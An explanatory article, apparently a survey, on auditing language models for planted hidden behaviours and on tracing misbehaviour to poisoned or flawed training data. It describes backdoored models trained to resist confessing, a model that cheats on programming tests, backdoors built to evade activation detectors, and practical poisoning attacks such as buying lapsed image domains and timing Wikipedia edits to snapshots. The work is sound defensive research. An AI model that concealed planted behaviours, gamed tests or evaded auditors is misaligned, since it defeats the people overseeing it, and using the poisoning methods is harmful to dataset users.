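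Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the investigator knows this. The benchmark therefore tests whether the investigator can identify the behaviour, not whether the investigator can distinguish models with planted behaviours from those without, and it gives no false-positive rate.

### The investigator's tools

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any was right. AuditBench compared chat alone with 12 setups that each added one tool, and ran each of the 13 setups 16 times on every model, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

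Five of the added tools required white-box access:

- **Sparse autoencoder features.** The tool ran 50 general questions through the model and listed the most active features at each token in layer 50. A language model removed features that concerned only grammar, and positions where the features had no common theme.
- **Logit lens.** A model turns its last layer's activations into scores for the next token by multiplying them by a fixed matrix W. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer's activations h, so W·h shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. The tool reported only positions where this early prediction differed sharply from the final one.
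- **Steering vectors (two tools).** These use a direction v built like that of Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe. Instead of measuring activations along v, the tool adds it to them, so that h becomes h + αv. One vector pushed the model towards honest answers (α = 0.75) and the other towards answers that begin like a confession (α = 1.25).
- **Activation oracles.** An oracle is a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. The tool queried it five times at each token.

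The black-box tools only changed how the investigator prompted the model. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer. User sampling makes the model write the user's message, much as Microsoft's scanner does to get leaked training data. Text completion drops the chat format. Each of these three also had an automated version, in which a second model wrote 20 or 100 different inputs at once and returned all the replies. The last tool supplied conversations from Petri, an auditing program that probes a model with a standard list of scenarios.

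### What the tools added

| Tools | Success rate, all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Text completion, automated | 58.0% |
| User sampling, automated | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, automated | 51.6% |
| The same three, used by hand | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

These figures come from a corrected edition of the paper. The March summary gave about 37% for chat alone and more than 50% for the best tools, so the correction did not change the main finding.

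The white-box tools had mixed results. On document-trained models with SFT, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On conversation-trained models with SFT they changed it by less than a point, and on KTO models they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Over all 56 models these effects almost cancel out. Steering towards honesty lowers the average, however. Without it, the other four tools average roughly three points above chat alone, which is a real gain but small next to the 16 to 22 points from automated prompting.

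The strongest evidence for interpretability comes from a document-trained model with SFT that expresses scepticism about AI regulation when someone discusses a specific law. The investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 with activation oracles. The March summary gave these two rates as 0% and 88%. With autoencoder features, the investigator succeeded in 8 runs, because the list it saw included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. It then asked about AI policy until the bias showed.

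This example is less decisive than it looks, because automated prefilling and automated text completion each succeeded in 15 runs without access to the model's internals. The model was also one of 12 that the team had used to develop its tools, so the result may overstate how well the tools work.

No white-box tool helped with the model that praises Anthropic researchers. Automated user sampling found this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both with SFT. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator followed up on them. A likely reason the white-box tools failed is that the oracle, autoencoder and logit lens read activations from 50 general questions. If none of those questions mentions Anthropic, those activations may contain little trace of the behaviour. Live probes have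 the same limitation with a dormant backdoor.

### An accidental case of bad training data

The correction shows how a fault in training data can be found. After the first release, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan a sample of 11,060 investigation transcripts for behaviour they had not planted. In 2,240 of them (20.3%), the target model finished its answer and then wrote the user's next message. All but five of these cases came from KTO models. The team traced the behaviour to the KTO training data, where on average 11.2% of the pairs gave a user's message as the desired output.

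They fixed the data, retrained the affected models and reran the experiments. In the worst model, the share of flagged responses fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms. Reading outputs had revealed the fault, but the explanation was in the training data, so an auditor who had just the finished model could only have guessed at the cause.

### Why good evidence didn't always help

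Some tools produced informative output but did not improve the investigator's success. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three causes.

The investigator often neglected useful tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered manual text completion, the investigator never used it. With the manual tool, it succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the automated version reliably exposed. When it did use the manual tool, it often prefilled words that the model would probably have written anyway.

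Noisy tools also distracted the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often output confessions to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. After reading the Petri summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of those runs it tested ideas from Petri, such as a desire for self-preservation.

Finally, the investigator often failed to turn a clue into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a good clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking for this kind of cheating. The investigator also misread black-box evidence. The Petri summaries clearly described a model that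 grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the investigator mistook this for flattery.

All three causes depend partly on the investigator. Haiku 4.5 was already a small model when the team chose it, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. A stronger investigator would presumably make better use of the autoencoder's clues, but it would also ask better questions in plain chat, so it isn't clear that interpretability tools would gain more than plain questioning.

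### Why the training method mattered so much

Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with SFT but only 22.2% on conversation-trained models with KTO. In the second group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and the best tool beat chat alone by only 2.1 percentage points.

Document training teaches the model a description of the behaviour, which it can repeat when a technique gets past its training against confessions. Text completion is particularly good at drawing out this description because it prompts the model to produce the kind of plain text it was trained on. On document-trained models, the automated version succeeded in 86.6% of runs with SFT and 82.6% with KTO. Since the four groups of models are the same size, its overall score of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on conversation-trained models. Those models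 had learned the behaviour without reading a description of it, and most of them rarely confessed even before they were trained not to.

KTO makes auditing even harder by explicitly penalising confessions. It is less clear why this also made the white-box tools less effective, since nobody trained the models to hide anything from an autoencoder or an oracle. This may be because several of these tools read the model's activations while it answered questions about its hidden traits. KTO had changed the model's behaviour in exactly that situation, so the relevant information may have been weaker inside the model as well as absent from the answer.

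Other work has found similar sensitivity to training. *How to train your model organism* (2026), a study of clinical models with planted biases, tested a relative of the logit lens. Among models with a gender bias, the tool revealed less about the bias in those that had kept more of the original model's chat quality (a correlation of −0.40). Among models with a race bias, it revealed more in those that were more accurate in their own domain (+0.49). So no simple rule predicts which poisoned models will be easy to read. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises the concern that a tool's success on implanted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

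### The case against white-box tools

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AuditBench* drew a harsher conclusion than the paper did. The commenter had expected white-box tools to have an advantage on models trained to resist black-box questioning, and called the lack of one significant evidence against using this kind of interpretability for audits. They also complained that the paper's discussion didn't convey how surprising the result was.

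Another commenter largely agreed but thought the result counted mainly against current tools, because researchers have explored only a small part of what white-box methods could do. A third commenter relayed the team's explanation of why chat alone did so well against models trained not to confess. According to this account, the training worked on many behaviours but not at all on others, ten guesses made success fairly easy, and it is hard to hide a behaviour from unfamiliar prompts.

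This doesn't answer the main criticism, and the paper answers it only partly. Sheshadri and colleagues say that raw white-box output is too long and noisy for an agent, and that turning it into a useful tool took several rounds of filtering. They also acknowledge that more work on the tools could improve the results. That supports the second commenter's narrower reading, but anyone who says that access to a single model's internals makes an audit much more effective now bears the burden of proof.

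### Comparing a model with its base version

All the tools in the original benchmark examined one model at a time. Later methods compare the suspect model with the base model it was fine-tuned from, so the auditor can ignore whatever the two share, as in Khilar's search for triggers. Anthropic likens this to programmers checking an update by reading the 50 lines that changed instead of the whole million-line program.

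*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes a simple way of doing this with the weights. For each weight matrix, the method subtracts the base version from the fine-tuned one and splits the difference into a sum of simple parts, using singular value decomposition (SVD):

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part changes the model along a single direction, and the numbers σ₁, σ₂ and so on give their strengths in descending order. The "stable rank" shows how far the first part dominates:

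stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

For example, if the strengths were 10, 3 and 1, it would be (100 + 9 + 1)/100 = 1.1. In the AuditBench model examined most closely, most matrices had values between 1 and 2. The method therefore keeps only the first part of each difference, adds it back to the base model, and asks the resulting model 15 questions designed to draw out a confession. GPT-5 then makes ten guesses from the answers.

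This succeeded on 85–98% of document-trained models but only 18–38% of conversation-trained ones. The proposed explanation is that the first part holds the planted behaviour and the weaker parts hold the training against confessions, so removing the weaker parts restores a model that confesses. This is unconfirmed, but it would explain the gap, since conversation-trained models rarely confessed in the first place. The scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the investigators were different models (GPT-5 and Haiku 4.5). The method suits models with a single hidden behaviour. On a model with 52 planted biases, keeping only the first part revealed none of them, and keeping three parts revealed only three.

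A comparison doesn't necessarily require white-box access. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that amplifying the differences between the two models' output scores matched the weight-based method. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, also use only output scores. They run both models over ordinary web text x and compute, for every token v in the vocabulary,

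Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ_fine-tuned(x) − ℓᵛ_base(x)

where ℓ is the score a model gives to v as the next token. At each position they note the tokens whose scores rose most, and then count which ones recur. A model fine-tuned on false claims about baking, for example, favours "cake" even in unrelated text. On models with planted biases, one pass produced tokens related to about a third of the biases. The method also beat an earlier one that compares activations, including when the team had diluted the fine-tuning data with ordinary text. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having the base model, and less from looking inside.

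In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a shared base model, each with a known behaviour, and then trained one small set of additional weights that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour. On AuditBench models, this adapter had a success rate of 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool, all before the correction. It also did fairly well on a realistic attack, in which someone fine-tunes a model to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The training data looks harmless or unreadable, so a description of it might raise no suspicion. In seven of nine such models, the descriptions produced with the adapter revealed at least once that the model no longer refused harmful requests, though they never mentioned the cipher.

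The adapter's reports need checking, however. It described deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from models that did underperform on purpose, but also in 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that didn't. *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything* found that supplying the opening words of the answer could make the adapter misreport almost every time.

An auditor who already suspects a particular behaviour can also compare how quickly the suspect model and its base model learn it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small share of the adjustable weights on 200 examples related to the suspected behaviour. Models with the hidden behaviour learned the examples more readily than the base model. The method worked without the trigger on all seven AuditBench models tested,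 but Kane and colleagues had selected models whose behaviour was clear to begin with, and they give no false-positive rate.

Documentation matters to all of these methods because the auditor has to know which base model to use. A model card that names the exact version and includes a cryptographic hash for checking the file would make the comparison straightforward. The base model also has to be clean. Hu and colleagues planted their agent backdoor during pretraining, so comparing the finished agent with its poisoned base could cancel out much of the evidence. Shenoy and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem. Their adapter reported two hidden behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when fine-tuning had added them to a clean base, but in only 8% and 10% when the base already had them.

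## Tracing bad behaviour back to the training data

The AuditBench team could explain why their models wrote the user's next message because they still had the training data and could search it for the cause. Training-data attribution makes this search systematic by estimating which training examples caused a given behaviour. It can find harmful examples that look harmless to a reader, and it works best when a small part of the dataset causes most of the harm. When the cause is spread thinly across the dataset, a record of where the data came from can be more useful than any analysis of the data.

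### Harm from narrow bad data

Training data can cause behaviour that it doesn't contain. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on bad answers in one narrow field starts giving malicious answers in unrelated ones. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in a single field, such as car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When a user asked the car-maintenance model for ten quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on subtly wrong answers, which are harder for a reviewer to spot, caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones.

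To find out why, the team used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. Of 2.1 million features, a "toxic persona" feature controlled the behaviour most strongly. In ordinary text, it activates on quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. The team proposes that the model learned to imitate such characters in pretraining, and that imitating one is an easy way to fit a dataset of bad advice.

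Wang and colleagues then mixed good and bad answers in different proportions. Misbehaviour appeared in their tests when 25% of the health answers were wrong or 75% of the code was insecure. In both cases, the toxic persona feature became clearly more active when 5% of the answers were bad, while the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

By that test, an alarm at 5% would be false. The team interprets it as an early warning, because the misbehaviour appeared once the share of bad data rose. That is reasonable for a developer who can stop and check the dataset. But the team already knew which feature to watch, because they had found it in badly misaligned models. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the top 100, so someone without that knowledge would have had to interpret a hundred features. The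 feature also doesn't show which records are bad.

### Persona vectors

Anthropic's persona vectors can score individual training records before training begins. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. The model produces answers that show the trait and answers that don't, and the vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets, as in Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe. The method can fail when a model resists showing the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) recovered the direction for one such trait by using the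 vector from a related fine-tuned model.

To screen a record, the defender takes the question x, the answer y in the dataset, and the answer y′ that the model would give by itself. The score, called the projection difference, is

score(x, y) = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where a stands for the activations at the chosen layer. Suppose a training answer scores 6 along the "evil" direction and the model's own answer scores 1. The difference of 5 suggests that training on this record would push the model towards the trait. If the question asks for a villain's speech, both answers might score 6, and the record would teach the model little that is new. Averaging the scores over a dataset gives a forecast of how far training will shift the model.

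Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested such scores in *Concept Influence* by removing records and retraining. They used four datasets, covering extreme opinions, medical advice, code and school mathematics, each with half good and half bad records. Removing the highest-scoring records substantially reduced the trait. Training on only the highest-scoring 10–20% could make a model more "evil" than training on the whole dataset. On the code dataset, the evil score was near 1 out of 100 after training on all the records and about ten times higher after training on only the highest-scoring ones.

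The scores were much less reliable on the mathematics dataset, where a simpler version without y′ sometimes failed completely. Presumably wrong sums and evil remarks produce model activations that have little in common, even if training on many wrong sums makes the model worse.

The team also tested a real collection of human-written conversations. Training on all of it raised an instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of records that the simpler version ranked safest produced the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. This is an impressive saving in data, although the evil score of 2.3 out of 100 was already low.

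A more serious limitation for a defender against poisoning is that someone has to name the trait first. Hu and colleagues hid their agent backdoor in ordinary-looking technical prose, and there is no obvious reason a vector for evil or sycophancy would flag it.

### Influence functions

Influence functions start from a behaviour, which can be any measurable output, and estimate how much each training record contributed to it. If φ is a number that measures the behaviour, the influence of record z is

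I(z) = −∇φ(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

- θ̂ is the set of trained weights.
- ∇φ(θ̂) lists how much the behaviour would change if each weight increased slightly.
- L(z, θ̂) is the model's loss, or error, on record z, and ∇L lists how that error would change with each weight.
- H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average error over the whole dataset curves as the weights move. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the pull of one record into the distance the weights would actually move.

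The formula follows from increasing the weight of record z in training by a small amount ε. The gradient of the reweighted loss must be zero at the new optimum, and differentiating that condition at ε = 0 gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0. Solving for dθ/dε and multiplying by ∇φ gives I(z). Removing one of n records corresponds to ε = −1/n.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, which is the number of tablets a day it recommends. It learns from three clinical notes with doses of 2, 2 and 8, and an attacker planted the last one. Training minimises the error ½(θ − y)², which gives the average, θ̂ = 4. The behaviour we are tracing is the recommended dose, so φ = θ and ∇φ = 1. The curvature H is also 1, so each record's influence is −(4 − y).

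| Record | Dose in note | ∇L | Influence | Predicted dose if removed | Actual dose if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | −2 | 4.67 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | −2 | 4.67 | 5 |
| C (planted) | 8 | −4 | +4 | 2.67 | 2 |

The method identifies the planted note but underestimates the effect of removing it, because the formula assumes a tiny change and removing one of three records is a large one. It also cannot detect that 8 is wrong. If two of the three notes were poisoned, they would still have positive influence on a high dose, but someone would have to recognise that the dose was too high.

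For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it or leave it out and compare gradients directly. Kowal and colleagues show that the projection difference simplifies the same idea further, with the trait as the behaviour. On 1,000 records, the projection difference took 142 seconds and an influence function took 1,161, not counting the time to prepare H. The slower gradient methods worked better when the training data bore little resemblance to the behaviour, as with the mathematics mistakes.

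Kowal and colleagues tested a way to trace a backdoor to the poisoned training records that doesn't require knowing the trigger. They trained a very small story-writing model, with 33 million parameters, to respond to the DEPLOYMENT trigger from the sleeper-agent work. They then looked for internal features that appeared only when the backdoored model processed the backdoor data, and ranked the training records by their influence on those features. The best version of the method scored 0.946 at finding the poisoned records, on a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect. The method needed the full training set and the model from before the poisoning, and the result comes from a toy model with a crude backdoor.

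### Harmful records that look harmless

Filters that read text may miss damaging records. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared influence scores with WildGuard, a model that classifies text as harmful or safe. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on about 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which it gave misaligned answers 45% of the time. They then tried different ways of choosing a fifth of the data to remove, and retrained the model 12 times for each.

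| A fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | about 45% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |

Five points is a small improvement, but every record in the dataset was bad advice, so the remaining four-fifths could still do harm. WildGuard also had an unusually hard task, because it had correctly labelled every record as unsafe and was being tested on whether it could identify the worse ones. When half of the advice was good, WildGuard separated good advice from bad almost perfectly, and filtering with it worked about as well as attribution. A text filter is therefore a sensible first step against visibly bad data, and attribution adds most when harmful records are hard to identify from their text.

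Fine-tuning on harmless instruction data can make a model easier to attack. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which He and colleagues chose 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. Fine-tuning on them raised the success rate of attacks on the model to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. The selected examples were mostly lists, bullet points and mathematics questions. An attacker could presumably select examples the same way, and a reviewer would find nothing in them to object to.

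Reddy and colleagues made the search practical for large datasets by leaving out H, using only the last four blocks of the network and storing 64 numbers per layer for each example. They scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public post-training dataset, in about an hour on eight GPUs. Removing the fifth of examples that most resembled unsafe answers reduced the success of automated jailbreaks by up to 22%, more than filtering with a language-model judge did, and largely preserved the models' abilities. The removed examples included failed tool calls and arithmetic told as a story.

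Nobody had planted these records, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the method would find deliberate poison. A separate test on pairs of insecure and secure programs gives some idea. The gradients ranked the insecure program as closer to the model's later malicious answers 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) traced bad behaviour to single tokens rather than whole records. They scored each token in the bad answers by how much fine-tuning had raised its likelihood, then retrained while ignoring the highest-scoring tokens. Emergent misalignment fell 23-fold in a Llama model and 36-fold in a Qwen model, while ignoring the same number of random tokens made no difference. In Llama, the harmful signal seemed to lie more in how confidently the flawed advice was expressed than in its vocabulary.

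### Searching for the exact words

If a suspicious output repeats its source word for word, a text search is a much simpler way to find that source than an influence function. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents such a search for the open OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all of the training data. It searches 3.2 billion documents, or about 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

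The search is fast because the system indexes every position in the corpus in advance, in alphabetical order of the words that follow. To find the longest match for a passage, it looks up where the passage would fall in that order and checks the two neighbouring entries. It then keeps the longest and most unusual matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance to the conversation.

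This search could be very useful once a defender has a suspicious string, such as a trigger that Microsoft's scanner extracted from a model. It would show which documents contain the string and, for most web pages, their addresses. It would not help with the car-advice model, because the suggestion to rob a bank need not appear anywhere in the car advice.

Small changes to the text also break exact matches. When *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) renamed the variables in programs, OLMoTrace did much worse than a competing method at finding the source of passages longer than 15 tokens. Liu and colleagues also warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output. A common false claim might appear in thousands of documents, so removing the ten displayed could change nothing. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a record,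 but Liu and colleagues consider them too computationally intensive for trillions of tokens.

### Traits with no visible source

Subliminal learning (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) is the hardest case to catch by inspecting the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" copy of the same base model on the rest, without the instruction. The student becomes more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

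A reader would see only numbers, and a text filter would have nothing to remove. Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student and teacher start with the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever the subject, moves the student towards the teacher. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a politically biased model could pass on its bias through code or mathematics.

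The effect is fragile, however. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights, and found that the trait transferred only when the add-on was neither too small nor too large. It disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. In one Qwen model, the share of answers naming the wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test used the same standing instructions as the training, but only to 12.9% with none. An attacker would have trouble relying on this. But Cloud and colleagues also saw the effect in GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method isn't public, so it is too early to dismiss it as a quirk of small open models.

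A related problem has already occurred in the development of a real model, OLMo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines the model's preference training, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The share of correct answers that the model abandoned when a user objected rose from 12% to 32%. Yet only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model wrongly giving in.

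Attribution also failed. The team scored each pair by how closely its activations matched the change in the model's behaviour. Filtering out 30,000 pairs with this method had reduced a different fault by 63%, but this time removing 60,000 pairs had no useful effect. A random sample of 75,000 pairs from the part of the data that accounted for most of the increase in sycophancy was enough to produce the full level, which suggests that no small subset was responsible.

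The names of the models that wrote the answers were far more informative. In that part, about half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one, and the larger model gave in to users 22.5 times as often. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the students' sycophancy (R² = 0.76). When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the student's rate fell to 0.6%. These teachers and students did not all share a base model, so the mechanism differs from subliminal learning, but a record of which models wrote the answers is just as useful.

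For the earlier Tülu 3 model, the team could not make this calculation, because the dataset doesn't state which model wrote each answer.

A useful record would include the model's instructions as well as its name. In the cat experiment, the teacher's trait came from its instructions. A developer who read the entry "numbers generated by Qwen2.5-7B" would learn that teacher and student share a base model, but not that the instructions involved cats. A malicious supplier could still leave the instructions out of the record.

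Egan and colleagues offer a way to look for an unknown trait. They fine-tune one base model separately on several datasets from the same teacher and record each change in the weights. The skills needed for each task should vary between datasets, while the trait should appear in all of them to much the same degree. They estimate the trait's direction as

û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average weight change and S measures how much the changes vary. For two unrelated directions, this amounts to dividing each average by its variance. A skill with an average of 10 and a variance of 25 scores 0.4, while a trait with an average of only 1 and a variance of 0.01 scores 100. Amplifying the resulting direction made models mention the hidden favourite animal in answers about other subjects. The formula always returns some direction, so a person still has to check whether it means anything. It also requires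 several datasets known to come from one teacher, which again depends on someone having recorded that.

### What a developer has to keep

Influence scores use the gradient of each record, and H depends on the whole dataset. If the developer has cleaned the data, removed duplicates or replaced a web page with a newer copy since training, the scores may miss the record that caused the bad behaviour. This kind of interpretability therefore depends on documentation, because the developer has to keep the exact version of the dataset used for each training run. A signature on the dataset could later show that nobody had altered it. Keeping the matching model also matters, since Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores worked best on the model that had produced them.

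### What an auditor can do without the data

An outside auditor who has the model's weights but not its training data can instead check whether the model produced a particular answer in its normal way. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) adapts influence functions for this check, which requires a small set of trusted examples on which the model behaves normally.

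The method makes many small random changes to the weights. After each one, it measures the model's error on every trusted example and on the suspect input, treating the model's original answer to that input as correct. If two inputs rely on the same internal machinery, their errors should rise and fall together. The score is the average correlation:

score(x) = average over trusted examples zᵢ of corr[ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

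Here w stands for the altered weights, ℓ for the error and ŷ for the model's original answer. A photograph of an aeroplane should correlate with trusted photographs of aeroplanes because the model relies on wings to recognise all of them. If the model classifies a photograph as an aeroplane only because of a planted checkerboard pattern, the correlation should be low.

The table gives the AUROC for language-model backdoors, next to the best of four detectors that look for unusual activations.

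| Trigger | Model | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string, after 1,024 training samples | Gemma 2 2B | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed string, after 4,096 samples | Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed string, after 4,096 samples | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's biography implies a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Backdoor trained to hide from activation detectors | Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

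The last row is the most encouraging, because disguising the activations doesn't automatically disguise how the answer depends on the weights. But nobody trained a backdoor to evade this method, and an AUROC doesn't give the false-positive rate at a strict threshold.

On image classifiers with 5% poisoned data, the method scored 0.93 on a measure that combines blocked attacks with preserved accuracy, and the best existing defence scored 0.83. Doing nothing scores 0.5. With 0.1% poisoned data, the method scored 0.63 and the best alternative 0.59. Part of that drop may be because the attacks were weaker, which left less for a defence to block. Keenan and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave each detector its best score, which an auditor could not do without labelled attacks.

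The method takes much more compute than a probe, so the team suggests using it only on inputs that a lighter monitor has already flagged. Like a probe, it works only when the trigger is in the input. An auditor can use it to detect an abnormal answer, but not to identify which training document caused it.

An auditor who lacks the training dataset could search a substitute. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did this for four open-weights models whose pretraining data is undisclosed. They identified features that control emergent misalignment, searched a million public web documents for text that activated them, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same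 content did. A document can therefore strongly activate a harmful feature without being able to cause the harm, and the auditor would still not know whether the developer had used it.

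## Published web datasets that attackers and auditors can both read

Vetter and colleagues had to search a substitute because the developers had not disclosed their pretraining data. Publishing a dataset or a list of its sources lets outsiders check the actual data, but it also lets attackers study it. For less than $60 a year, an attacker could have used published lists to swap images in any of ten popular datasets. An outside auditor used one such list to find links to illegal images that the dataset's own filters had missed. Storing a hash of every image, the main defence against the swaps, later helped the maintainers remove those links.

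### Lapsed web addresses

Many image datasets are published as an index of web addresses and captions, because copying hundreds of terabytes of other people's pictures would be expensive and could raise privacy and copyright problems. Users download the images themselves, sometimes years later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that the image at an address may have changed by then. They called the resulting attack split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different data.

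The easiest way to change an image is to buy its domain after the owner stops paying for it. In the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined in 2022, between 0.3% and 6.5% of the images were on expired domains. Not all of these domains were for sale, but an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of any of the datasets for less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, an index published by the nonprofit LAION, that is about 40,000 images. One dataset was vulnerable on the day of its release, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had already expired.

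The attack affects only people who download the images after the domain changes hands. To find out how many did, the team bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error instead of an image. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

The attacker can't edit the captions but can choose domains whose images already have captions that suit the attack. In a private copy of LAION-400M, the team replaced 1,000 images whose captions contained a word such as "apple" with a single unrelated picture. They did the same for nine other words and pictures, then trained a model on the altered copy. In six of the ten cases, the model gave the picture the false label, although each attack changed only 0.00025% of the dataset. A similar attack made the safety filter of an image generator, Stable Diffusion, reject nine of ten harmless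 pictures.

Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had done this in practice. They searched two of the datasets for domains where both the owner and the images had changed, and the only match was a domain reseller showing adverts.

### Timed edits to Wikipedia

Developers who train on Wikipedia use regular snapshots of it, because Wikipedia doesn't allow them to crawl the live site. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time would rarely end up in a snapshot. But in 2022 the snapshot software started on the 1st and 20th of each month and read the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An attacker could therefore predict when it would reach article i:

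tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

Here t₀ is the start of the new snapshot, and the bracketed term is how long the software took to reach the article last time. If the software read an article five hours into the previous snapshot, it would read that article about five hours into the next one. Most predictions were correct to within about 30 minutes.

Roughly a third of reverts took more than an hour. From these figures, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get false edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from about 1% to 25%, and most were higher than for English. The team acknowledges that Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried this on such a scale. An attacker who targeted only a few articles would be less likely to be noticed and could keep trying.

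### The cost of hashes and safer snapshots

Cryptographic hashes protect against swapped images. The maintainer computes a hash of every image and publishes it in the index. The user's software computes the hash again after downloading and discards any image that doesn't match.

This stops the swaps, but it also rejects images that a website has merely resized or recompressed. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 dataset CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore discard 62% of the images still online. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design an image to fool it.

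Hashes can also be computed too late to detect tampering. LAION collected its larger index, LAION-5B, in 2022 but computed the hashes in early 2023, so if an attacker replaced an image between those dates, the replacement would match the hash.

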